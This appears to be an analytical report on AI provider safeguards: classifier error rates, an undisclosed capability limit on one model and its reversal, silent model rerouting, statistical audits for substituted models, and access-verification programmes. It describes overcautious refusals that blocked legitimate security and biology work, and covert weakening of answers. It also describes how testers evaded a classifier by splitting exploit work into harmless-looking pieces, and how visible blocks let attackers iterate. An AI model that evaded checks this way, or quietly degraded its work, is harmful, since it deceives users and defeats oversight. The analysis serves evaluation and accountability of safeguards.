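| Harmful requests stopped | 190 | 198 |
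| Harmful requests missed | 10 | 2 |
| Harmless requests stopped | 4,999 | 29,994 |
| Harmless requests stopped for each harmful one | 26 | 151 |

Even the looser setting flags about 26 harmless requests for every harmful one. It wrongly flags only half a percent of harmless requests, but these outnumber harmful ones by about 5,000 to 1.

The stricter setting stops eight more harmful requests but also blocks 24,995 more harmless ones, or about 3,124 for each additional harmful request. It is the better choice only if $H$ is more than 3,124 times $B$. The average of 151 in the table is misleading here because it covers all 198 harmful requests stopped, rather than just the last eight. The stricter setting is easy to defend if the harmful requests could each help someone make a pathogen, but it almost certainly isn't worthwhile if they would produce slightly better phishing emails.

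The example treats every request as independent, but a real attacker who is blocked can rephrase and try again. If each new version had a separate 5% chance of getting past the looser setting, an attacker who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of getting through at least once. In practice, a classifier that catches one version will often catch the next, and repeated attempts can draw attention to the account. But a 95% catch rate still doesn't mean that the provider stops 95% of attackers.

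### Fewer blocks, measured in different ways

Anthropic has published more figures about its blocking than OpenAI has about the additional checks. Most of Anthropic's figures measure how often the classifiers are triggered.

The launch figure for Fable 5 was that under 5% of sessions included a fallback. This isn't an error rate, and it can't be read as a rate per request because a session can contain many requests. If each session had 50 requests, and each request had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, about 4.9% of sessions would include a fallback.

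Later in June Anthropic made the cybersecurity classifier stricter. It reported that the new version blocked the bypass from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. According to Anthropic, much weaker models could find the same flaws, so blocking this behaviour probably prevented very little harm.

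In biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its restrictions in August. It had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that people in other fields could use the model weeks or months sooner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. They then checked that it still "generally" flagged harmful and dual-use research questions.

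In Anthropic's testing, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the benefit went to people asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework, and to doctors and nurses with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5 because, Anthropic says, legitimate research can involve the same steps as weapons work. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

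In August, the 85% figure referred to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both claims could be true, but the September one is narrower and doesn't cover researchers.

The 60% figure for cybersecurity has a similar problem. Anthropic says near the top of the announcement that Fable 5.1's safeguards block 60% fewer false positives. Further down, it reports an average of about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. These are different measures, because an intervention can be a correct flag. Axios reported more carefully that "some users" could see roughly 60% fewer interventions.

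Part of the fall also came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for flaws, which the previous safeguards often blocked. It still isn't allowed to write exploits, conduct penetration tests, or look for flaws in compiled programs when the source code isn't available. Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more typical of attackers. Allowing source code searches was probably a good decision, since defenders usually have their own source code and attackers often don't. But because the rules changed, the 60% figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier.

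Some evidence suggests that the classifier did improve. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of the purely defensive work that the rules were always meant to allow, such as secure coding and incident response, than Fable 5 did. It also held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that had 400 calls to the model per attempt, saw when it was blocked, and could go back and try something else. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive work than Opus 5 did, because Anthropic gave it a wider safety margin to match its stronger abilities.

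The loosening continued in November. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards as strong as before. The 55% shouldn't be multiplied by the earlier 60%, because it measures blocked requests in tests, while the 60% measures interventions per session.

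### Missed harmful requests

Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's cybersecurity coverage test. This is reassuring about the kinds of attack Anthropic had thought of, but the test can't show what share of harmful requests get through in real use, because nobody has a complete list of them.

Attackers can also split up a task. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to produce exploits for publicly known flaws. It never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, its testers hid the target and the overall aim from the model and broke the work into pieces that looked defensive or educational and that Anthropic's rules permit. In four of those sessions, they got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the missing parts.

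Anthropic replies that these attacks took a lot of manual effort and that weaker models would probably do about as well on their own. If so, Fable 5.1 added little. The method still exposes a limit of any classifier that judges one conversation at a time, because under the rules it was correct to allow each piece. A stricter cut-off wouldn't fix this without blocking a lot of ordinary programming.

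*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports both a catch rate and a false positive rate, though for a system that works after the answer rather than blocking it. Anthropic asks Claude to briefly assess the safety of the conversation it has just had. On Fable 5, these assessments flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That rate would be a serious problem for a system that blocks answers, but here a false positive takes some review time and the customer still gets an answer.

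The comparison uses another classifier's output, so it doesn't count harmful conversations that both systems miss. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, although they don't quantify it in the paper's summary.

### Who bears the false positives

An average fallback rate is a poor guide to the rate in any particular profession. If a group responsible for 2% of sessions had a fallback in every one, the overall rate would still be below 5% as long as everyone else's was no higher than 3%. Anthropic's own advice suggests that rates differ widely between professions. The company tells people doing cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates, and it doesn't recommend the Fable models for professional biology research or drug development.

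Evidence about individual professions is mostly anecdotal. When Fable 5 came out, Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organisation SANS Institute, told the security news site CSO that the model had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. The rules that Anthropic published a few weeks later list incident response as benign, so at least some of this rerouting was mistaken by Anthropic's own standard. One expert's experience in launch week doesn't show how often such mistakes happened, and Anthropic has since reduced false positives on this kind of work.

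Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". This leaves out a larger group, the honest users whose requests the classifier is intended to block. When an honest virologist asks about a virus and gets Opus 5 instead, the case doesn't count as an error, but it is still a loss of $B$ in the decision rule. The false positive rate could therefore be zero even if every virologist were blocked.

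The measurements depend on Anthropic's judgement in another way. To find out how often Fable 5.1 blocks defensive coding, Anthropic took a sample of cybersecurity traffic from two older Opus models and had a language model use Anthropic's policy to decide which sessions were purely defensive. This is a practical way to process a large sample while protecting customers' privacy. But if the policy defines defensive work wrongly, the test will misclassify sessions in the same way. The sample would also miss any security team that had already stopped using Claude because of the blocks.

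A provider could publish more useful figures without revealing how to evade its classifiers. It could recruit working virologists, penetration testers and hospital staff, let them label their own ordinary requests as harmless, and publish the share of those requests that it blocks for each group. It could also publish the share of attacks written by outsiders that it catches at the same cut-off. Customers could then estimate the ratio of $H$ to $B$ that the provider had chosen on their behalf, and challenge that choice.

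## Whether users are told about a restriction

A customer who gets a weaker answer can rephrase the request, complain, apply for an exemption or go to another provider, but only after finding out that the answer was weaker. The provider decides how easy that is to discover. Its options range from an explicit notice to silence:

| What the provider discloses | Example | What the customer can work out |
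|---|---|---|
| A notice with a reason | The notice OpenAI planned for Codex in February 2026, with a link to its verification programme | That another model answered, why, and how to seek an exemption |
| A notice without a reason | The GPT-5.6 message "This content can't be shown" | That OpenAI withheld something |
| A field in the technical response | The model name in Codex logs, before the notices arrived | Which model answered, if the customer reads logs |
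| A line in a system card | Fable 5's original limits on frontier model development | That some answers are weaker, but not which ones |
| Nothing | Companies that altered Meta's Llama models without announcing it in 2024 | Nothing, without a statistical test |

Disclosure can vary within one product. Anthropic notifies people of a flag when they use Fable 5 in its own apps, but a company that builds on the model learns of a flag only from the technical response, and then decides whether to tell its own users.

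### The hidden limits on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it promised to notify users whenever it sent a request about cybersecurity, biology or distillation to a weaker model. But it wrote in the 319-page system card that its safeguards for requests about frontier model development would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer those requests itself, but less well. Anthropic has since removed the passage, which the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) copied at the time.

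Anthropic listed three kinds of method it could use: changing the prompt before it reaches the model, adding a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction), or attaching a small set of extra trained weights (parameter-efficient fine-tuning). *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic as expecting "minimal behavioral impact" beyond making the model less useful for building frontier models.

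Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could have been large. If they sent 0.1% of all requests and accounted for all the affected traffic, Anthropic would have weakened about 30% of their answers. If they were ten times as active as the average customer, it would have weakened about 3%.

Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction was that Claude might speed up other developers who build powerful systems without comparable safeguards, though the company said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a technical barrier against customers willing to break those terms.

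The backlash began within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that quietly becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned AI". He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible, if frustrating, cybersecurity and biology filters, and asked why AI research didn't get a visible filter too. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that other critics worried academics would be unable to benchmark the model or use it for public-interest research.

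Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected further objections. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, suggested that the limits would hurt people developing AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research. Others objected mainly to the commercial advantage for Anthropic. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons to restrict this work, but called the initial approach a serious mistake. One can accept the restriction but reject the secrecy, as Anthropic did when it reversed course.

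Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The company apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It revised the system card on 11 June and recorded the change in a log at the front. Lambert welcomed the speed of the change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

### Can a hidden safeguard be narrower?

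In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust and takes longer to build. It said a hidden safeguard could be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

Telling users about a restriction can make it easier to evade, because a visible block gives an attacker immediate feedback. The attacker can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, so the provider also has to block a wide range of similar requests. Without a notice, the attacker has to judge from the quality of the answer whether a restriction was applied, which is slower and less certain. The provider may then need a smaller safety margin and flag fewer harmless requests.

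But the customers Anthropic was most worried about were unusually well placed to notice the limits. A company that trains frontier models can run the code it receives, measure how fast a training job goes and compare the result with its own engineers' work. Anthropic had also disclosed that the limits existed, so any serious competitor would have known to check. A graduate student with one training script and little computing power would have had much more trouble telling deliberate weakening from an ordinary mistake.

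Secrecy also makes each false positive more harmful, which raises $B$, the loss from restricting a harmless request, in the decision rule for blocking. An honest customer who is told about a fallback gets a somewhat weaker answer and knows to treat it as one. If the limit is hidden, the same customer may build on a bad answer or spend days looking for a fault that the provider introduced. A hidden safeguard could therefore do more harm to honest users than a visible one, even if it has fewer false positives.

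Secretly weakening some answers also harms users whose own answers are unaffected. If a provider deliberately weakens its answers to 3 requests in 10,000 and nobody can tell which, everyone working near the restricted area has to wonder about all of their results.

Visible fallback makes benchmark scores easier to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. An outside researcher who tested a secretly weakened model would have had only the lower score, and might have published it as a finding about the model's ability.

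Altering a model while it runs can have side effects, too. According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the hidden safeguards caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model. The company found no increase in apparent distress with the version it released, but that result doesn't show that harmless answers stayed accurate.

Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives after it switched to visible safeguards, and it was probably right, since the visible filters already in place were crude. On 10 June, Understanding AI's reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a downgrade. By the next day, the same question got a normal answer. A user can report a silly error like this one if the provider shows it. Without published false positive rates, outsiders can't tell how much accuracy Anthropic gave up.

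A delayed notice might have preserved some of the benefit of secrecy. If Anthropic had told account holders each week which answers it had weakened, attackers would have had much slower feedback, and researchers could still have discarded the affected results before publishing. Weekly notices would not have helped someone who needed a reliable answer the same day.

### Rerouting in Codex

OpenAI had run into a similar problem four months earlier, when it was using automated monitors to look for suspicious cybersecurity activity on GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of 5 February, warned that developers and security professionals "may be impacted" but didn't mention that they could be given a different model.

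On 12 February a paying Codex user noticed that the tool had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logs and found the name of an older model, GPT-5.2, in the record of a completed response. The user's post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), linked to issue 11561 in openai/codex, OpenAI's public repository for the tool's code and bug reports. The user later wrote that the rerouting had returned despite a completed identity check.

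One log shows that the switch happened but not how common it was. Some of the mistaken flags appear to have come from a bug. After OpenAI fixed it, the affected users could continue without verification. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cyber Safety*, its help page for Codex, that it may occasionally flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected the measures to affect a very small portion of traffic.

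The lack of a notice mattered more because OpenAI was applying the checks to whole accounts, so a flagged customer could end up with GPT-5.2 for ordinary programming as well as security work. Customers could fix this by verifying their identity on a separate page, but one who thought the model was just performing poorly had no reason to go there. OpenAI said it planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases.

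Customers who used the model through OpenAI's API could get a clearer signal. In a developer forum thread, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user pasted what appears to be OpenAI's explanation that it might temporarily revoke access and return an error labelled "cyber_policy" if suspicious traffic passed a threshold. An error is more disruptive than a silent switch, but the developer can see from it what to fix.

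OpenAI then added notices, first in a test version of the command-line tool. It promised them in its other Codex clients within days and gave users a command for reporting mistakes. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI had not publicly argued for keeping the switch secret. It seems to have started rerouting before it finished building the notices. That is a more ordinary failure, but it had much the same effect on users.

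### Rerouting in ChatGPT

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering). This would happen whichever model the user had selected. Later that month, subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o complained that another model was answering some of their messages without notice.

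Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on X that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. The system switched models only temporarily, message by message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

OpenAI's aim here differed from its aim in Codex. It believed the reasoning model would handle a distressed person better, so it didn't regard the switch as a downgrade. A banner about a safety system could also upset someone in a crisis. Still, adults who had paid for a particular model were getting a different one, and telling users when they ask helps only those who already suspect a switch.

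Asking a model what it is can also be unreliable. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) found that models could usually state no more than their family name and developer. They answered direct questions about details such as size correctly less than 5% of the time. When the researchers added a hidden instruction telling other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models identified themselves correctly much less often. The accuracy of ChatGPT's answer therefore depends on the information OpenAI gives it.

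### Detecting a different model from its answers

Outsiders can instead compare the text of the answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, so one answer proves little about which model wrote it. But over many answers to the same prompts, two models use some words at different rates.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor collects one sample of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service under suspicion, then measures how similar the answers are within each sample and between the two. The measure, $k$, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the samples is

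$$D = \overline{k}_{\text{trusted}} + \overline{k}_{\text{service}} - 2\,\overline{k}_{\text{between}},$$

where each bar means an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. As an invented example, suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the service match at 14, and one from each match at 10. Then $D = 12 + 14 - 20 = 6$. If both samples came from the same model, $D$ would be close to zero.

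To find out whether 6 is surprisingly large, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle all the answers, split them into two random groups and recalculate $D$. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the trusted copy.

Gao and colleagues tried this with 25 Wikipedia snippets in five languages, asking for continuations of up to 50 tokens. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included storing the weights at lower precision to save money and adding a statistical watermark to the text. In a separate experiment, the test also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time, even on prompts unrelated to the new training data.

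The researchers then tested 31 commercial services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. The test doesn't show why a service differs. Some of the 11 may have had faulty settings, although a few differed from the real model as much as a different model would have.

### Partial substitution

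A provider that replaces only some answers is much harder to catch. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a lower-precision copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into those of the original. When the copy supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest service by chance. A provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and use the original model for those.

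Two methods from 2026 do better. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers or strings. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own habits. The researchers train a classifier on these habits and set a cut-off for answers that look untypical of the advertised model. If a share $a$ of the real model's answers and a share $q$ of the substitute's pass the cut-off, and the auditor sees a share $f$, the estimated fraction of substituted answers is

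$$\hat{\epsilon} = \frac{f-a}{q-a}.$$

With invented values of $a = 2\%$, $q = 62\%$ and $f = 20\%$, the estimate is 30%. For pairs of commercial models distinct enough to test, the method detected 30% substitution with an average power of 85% and a false positive rate of 1.7%. It estimated the substituted fraction to within 4 percentage points when the substitute was a model already studied.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, instead looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs that model locally and calculates a score for each answer:

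$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of the token at position $t$ under the model (higher for less likely tokens), $H_t$ is the expected surprisal at that position, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the surprisal. An honest provider's choice of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts for a common shift. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with the counts from honest services under a range of settings.

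With 200 requests, this method detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, for under $0.16. It wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. An adapted version of the 2024 test, calibrated to tolerate the same honest settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions in the comparison. However, *API-TAIL* also reports one setting in which its method never detected an earlier version of the same model substituted at a 10% rate, even with 400 requests.

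These audits are already useful against resellers. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a study in which about 45.8% of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, failed an identity check. One product sold as GPT-5 resembled a much smaller Chinese model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the 2024 test to three such resellers and found that one reseller's GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. It also cautions that passing doesn't prove that a service is faithful to the original model, because the result covers only the samples tested.

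### Testing a provider's own restrictions

These methods are harder to use on the provider that developed the model, because each needs a trusted source for comparison. Anyone can download Llama, but only Anthropic can supply an authentic sample of Fable 5. An outsider can compare this month's answers with last month's, which would reveal a change but not a restriction that was there from the start.

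The restrictions also depend on the subject. Snippets from Wikipedia and requests for random numbers are unlikely to trigger a classifier for cybersecurity or frontier model development. At a rate of 0.03%, even a random sample of 200 requests from real traffic has only about a 6% chance of including a weakened answer. An auditor would have to send many requests on the restricted subject, which might get the account flagged.

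Tiers offer one way to test for a restriction without a trusted sample. A vetted customer with fewer safeguards could send the same prompts about a restricted area through its own account and a default one, then test whether the answers differ. This would work only if the vetted tier removed the safeguard being tested and the provider allowed the comparison.

Providers could also let customers use the hardware to check what is running on it. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area and produce a signed record of the software and weights inside. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced total output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but by about 15% with a single request. The provider would have to adopt the system and publish enough about its software for outsiders to interpret the record. To reveal the hidden limits on Fable 5, the record would also have to cover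 the code that altered prompts and activations, since checking only the main model's weights could miss both kinds of change.

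## Verifying users for less restricted access

A customer who knows that a safeguard is blocking legitimate work can ask the provider to relax it. Providers handle most of these requests through verification programmes, which give users fewer restrictions once they prove who they are and what they do. Verification gives the provider information about the user that a classifier can't get from the text of a request.

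Providers have borrowed much of the procedure from banking, where it is called "know your customer". Before opening an account, a bank must by law establish who the customer is and, for most companies, who owns the business. It must then watch for transactions that don't fit what it knows about the customer. Anthropic and OpenAI also check identity documents and monitor what customers do afterwards. The main difference is that the two companies largely set their own requirements for access, while legislators and regulators set the minimum checks for banks and inspect their compliance.

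### A small firm applies to Anthropic

Take an invented penetration-testing firm with six testers, whose daily work Anthropic blocks in the default tier. The firm can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026. Anthropic described them as follows in early December:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | User cap | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, building attack detection, sorting and confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
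| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, imitating real attackers, writing exploits and other offensive tools | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | 25 | None set |

Every tier includes the Mythos models, with cybersecurity safeguards that vary by tier. A freelance researcher on a paid plan can apply for Defense Access and may be using Mythos within days. Eight months earlier, Anthropic limited the first version to selected organisations. Some activities are prohibited in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and the mass destruction of data. Biology safeguards also stay in place.

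The firm needs Red Team Access, because Defense Access doesn't cover breaking into systems. If it uses Claude through a Team plan, it first has to open an Enterprise account or a Claude Console account, which is for developers who call the model from their own programs. Anthropic treats a company's Claude and Console accounts as separate organisations, and approval for one doesn't carry over. An administrator applies once for the whole firm and can't edit or withdraw the application afterwards.

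The administrator then needs a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, possibly a live selfie, and the firm's legal name, address and registration number. According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, Anthropic may hold a scan of the document, a photo or video of the person, and measurements of their face after an identity check.

Next, the firm has to show that it is a real testing business. Anthropic accepts any one of four proofs in the firm's own name:

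- a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public register of known software flaws
- authority to issue entries in that catalogue
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
- a recognised accreditation for security testing

A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

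These documents make deception slower and more expensive, though they can't prove that a firm is honest. A criminal using the small-firm route would have to keep a company going for a year and find two qualified people, and would lose that investment if Anthropic discovered the fraud. The CVE route looks weaker, because a credit for finding a real flaw is good evidence of a firm's skill but little evidence that it always works with permission.

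The list also excludes some honest applicants. A tester who works alone can't get Red Team Access as an individual. If the same tester applies as a one-person company without a CVE credit or an accreditation, they have no second certified colleague to list on the form. Experienced testers who left a large employer six months ago to start their own firm would be turned down because the firm's registration is too recent.

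### Security controls and set-up

The firm must also declare that it has six security controls: logins that resist phishing, API keys replaced at least every seven days, accounts on the company's own domain, devices under its control, limits on outgoing network traffic, and background checks. An API key is a long password that lets a program send requests to the model. Anthropic can enforce some of these controls itself. In Console, Red Team Access works only with API keys turned off, which is stricter than the application's requirement to replace them every seven days.

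Anthropic wants these controls because a thief who gets into an approved account inherits its permissions. The same concern probably explains the user caps. Suppose, as an invented example, that each account has a 0.5% chance per year of falling to a thief, independently of the others. The chance that a firm with $n$ accounts loses at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.005)^n,$$

which is about 3% for six testers and 31% for 75. A provider that doubled the cap would have to expect more thefts even if every person it approved were honest.

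After the firm applies, Anthropic emails a decision or asks for more information. In October Anthropic aimed to respond to all applicants within seven business days. By December it had shortened the target to two days for Defense Access and lengthened it to two weeks for Red Team Access, where high demand was causing further delay. A firm that qualifies for Defense Access gets it while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. A rejected firm can reapply after seven days and can still use the default models.

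Even a successful application covers only "internal use", meaning work on the firm's own code, products and infrastructure. A bank's in-house team could start testing at this point, but nearly all of the invented firm's work is for clients. Anthropic requires a separate application for that, which it aims to process in about one week. The firm would normally register as a managed service, in which its own staff operate Claude, review the output and give the client only the finished work. The client can't prompt the model or see its raw output. If the firm starts client work without this approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

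To turn on the access in Console, the administrator still has to create a separate workspace, add the testers named in the application and switch on the tier. Every administrator of the organisation counts towards the cap, and if the firm exceeds it, all its workspaces lose the special access until the firm is back within the limit. If Anthropic meets its targets, the firm will wait about three weeks before it can use Claude on a client's system. Anthropic warns that approved users may still run into refusals and blocks on permitted work.

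### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's counterpart began in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber. Since August it has had two tiers above the default. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, and Daybreak Red is for penetration testing, exploit development and advanced research. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and at Anthropic only for Defense Access.

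Before an individual researcher can start OpenAI's identity check, they need a paid plan, two secure ways of signing in and a physical security key, a small device that the user connects at login to prove they have it. The key must send OpenAI signed information about its model, and OpenAI excludes at least two models by name. These requirements provide stronger evidence than a declaration, but they cost the researcher some money. The security settings also disable passwords and the usual email recovery, so someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

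Anthropic tells a small testing firm which documents to prepare, while OpenAI gives applicants a list of factors, including identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A company whose products protect millions of computers can easily show that ability, but a six-person firm with local clients may find it harder, even if its work is just as legitimate.

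OpenAI's rules on client work are also less clear than Anthropic's. OpenAI allows approved users to test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but prohibits using Daybreak in "customer-facing workflows". A penetration testing firm works on a customer's system and writes a report for that customer, so it would probably have to ask OpenAI which rule applies. OpenAI directs companies with external uses to a separate partner programme. In August, Axios reported, OpenAI was already letting Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and other large companies use the models in their products and in work for customers.

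### One request at different levels of access

In May OpenAI published sample answers from each level of the earlier scheme. One request was for a program demonstrating a publicly known flaw in web software. In the default tier, OpenAI either flagged the request or had GPT-5.5 decline it and offer safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the program and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

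The user then asked the model to use the exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check the user's own systems. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for the most trusted users, built a tool for the attack and tried it on a practice server.

The follow-up contained a web address but no evidence that the site's owner had agreed to a test. At the highest level, OpenAI was relying on its approval of the user to cover the particular job. Any programme that vets people in advance has this limit, because a provider can establish that a firm generally does authorised work but can't easily establish that each client owns the server being tested. Anthropic asks in-house and government testing teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It doesn't list that confirmation among the evidence it asks for from outside testing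 firms, where mistakes about ownership seem more likely.

### When approval changes very little

Passing a verification check doesn't guarantee that the model will be more helpful. In OpenAI's August test of advanced requests, Blue access raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%, because it left the model's trained refusals in place. The retrained GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the requests.

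A provider can fairly easily switch off a separate classifier for one account. Trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so relaxing them for some customers usually means training another version and running it alongside the original. Even that version may still refuse too much. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, but it completed only 57.3% of the same requests, and approved researchers complained that it kept refusing their requests.

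The balance between training and outer checks seems to differ in GPT-6 Astra, which went from completing 2.4% of requests for a program demonstrating a flaw to 92% under Blue access. The August test used different requests, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these, but OpenAI had probably moved more of the restriction out of the model and into settings it could change for each tier.

Most Blue users haven't received that version of Astra, however. At the end of November, OpenAI listed the following permissions:

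| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Default safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Default safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval for this model |

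An independent researcher with Blue access therefore has to choose between the newest general models with default safeguards and older ones with fewer refusals. Individuals can't apply for Red, so they have no ordinary way to get the newest models with fewer refusals. OpenAI said in November that it was working to extend Astra's reduced refusals to Blue customers, and it then did so for Blue users inside organisations that already had Red approval. The researcher's Blue approval becomes less useful each time OpenAI releases a better model and leaves it out of Blue.

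### Biology programmes

Both companies restrict access to biology capabilities more tightly than access to cybersecurity capabilities, and independent scientists have fewer ways to get access. Anthropic started with individual exceptions. It said in its call for applications to the *Rare disease research grants*, which closed in early August, that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". It didn't say in advance which projects would qualify.

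Anthropic followed this with a formal programme developed with the US government. *Expanding support for scientists*, published by Anthropic on 27 August 2026, announced that the first participants had enrolled. Other professional biologists and chemists could use only the Opus models for that work. In September Anthropic said it expected to open enrolment for Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities soon. The Life Sciences Verification Program was still invitation-only at that time, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide from the technology vendor IntuitionLabs.

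The August announcement also included 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists. To get them, the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution had to verify their position, and could then add other members of the lab. This verification made Claude cheaper but did not loosen its biology safeguards, so a virologist verified as the head of a university laboratory would still get the same blocks as before.

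OpenAI has separate access programmes for its general-purpose and specialised models. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI invites organisations to apply to use the general-purpose models for work such as vaccine development, diagnostics and public health. Applicants must show that their research fits their institution's mission. OpenAI asks for this to distinguish "credible, well-governed life-sciences users" from people with no legitimate scientific need.

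For more advanced work, OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models specialised in life sciences. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers:

| Tier | Intended work | Models | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosalind Discovery | Reviewing literature, analysing data, interpreting protocols, planning experiments | An existing Rosalind 5.5 model with its own safeguards | Review of the organisation, and stricter monitoring than in Research |
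| Rosalind Research | Frontier biological work | GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research, plus GPT-6 Rosalind Research for a limited set of organisations | Additional review and approval |

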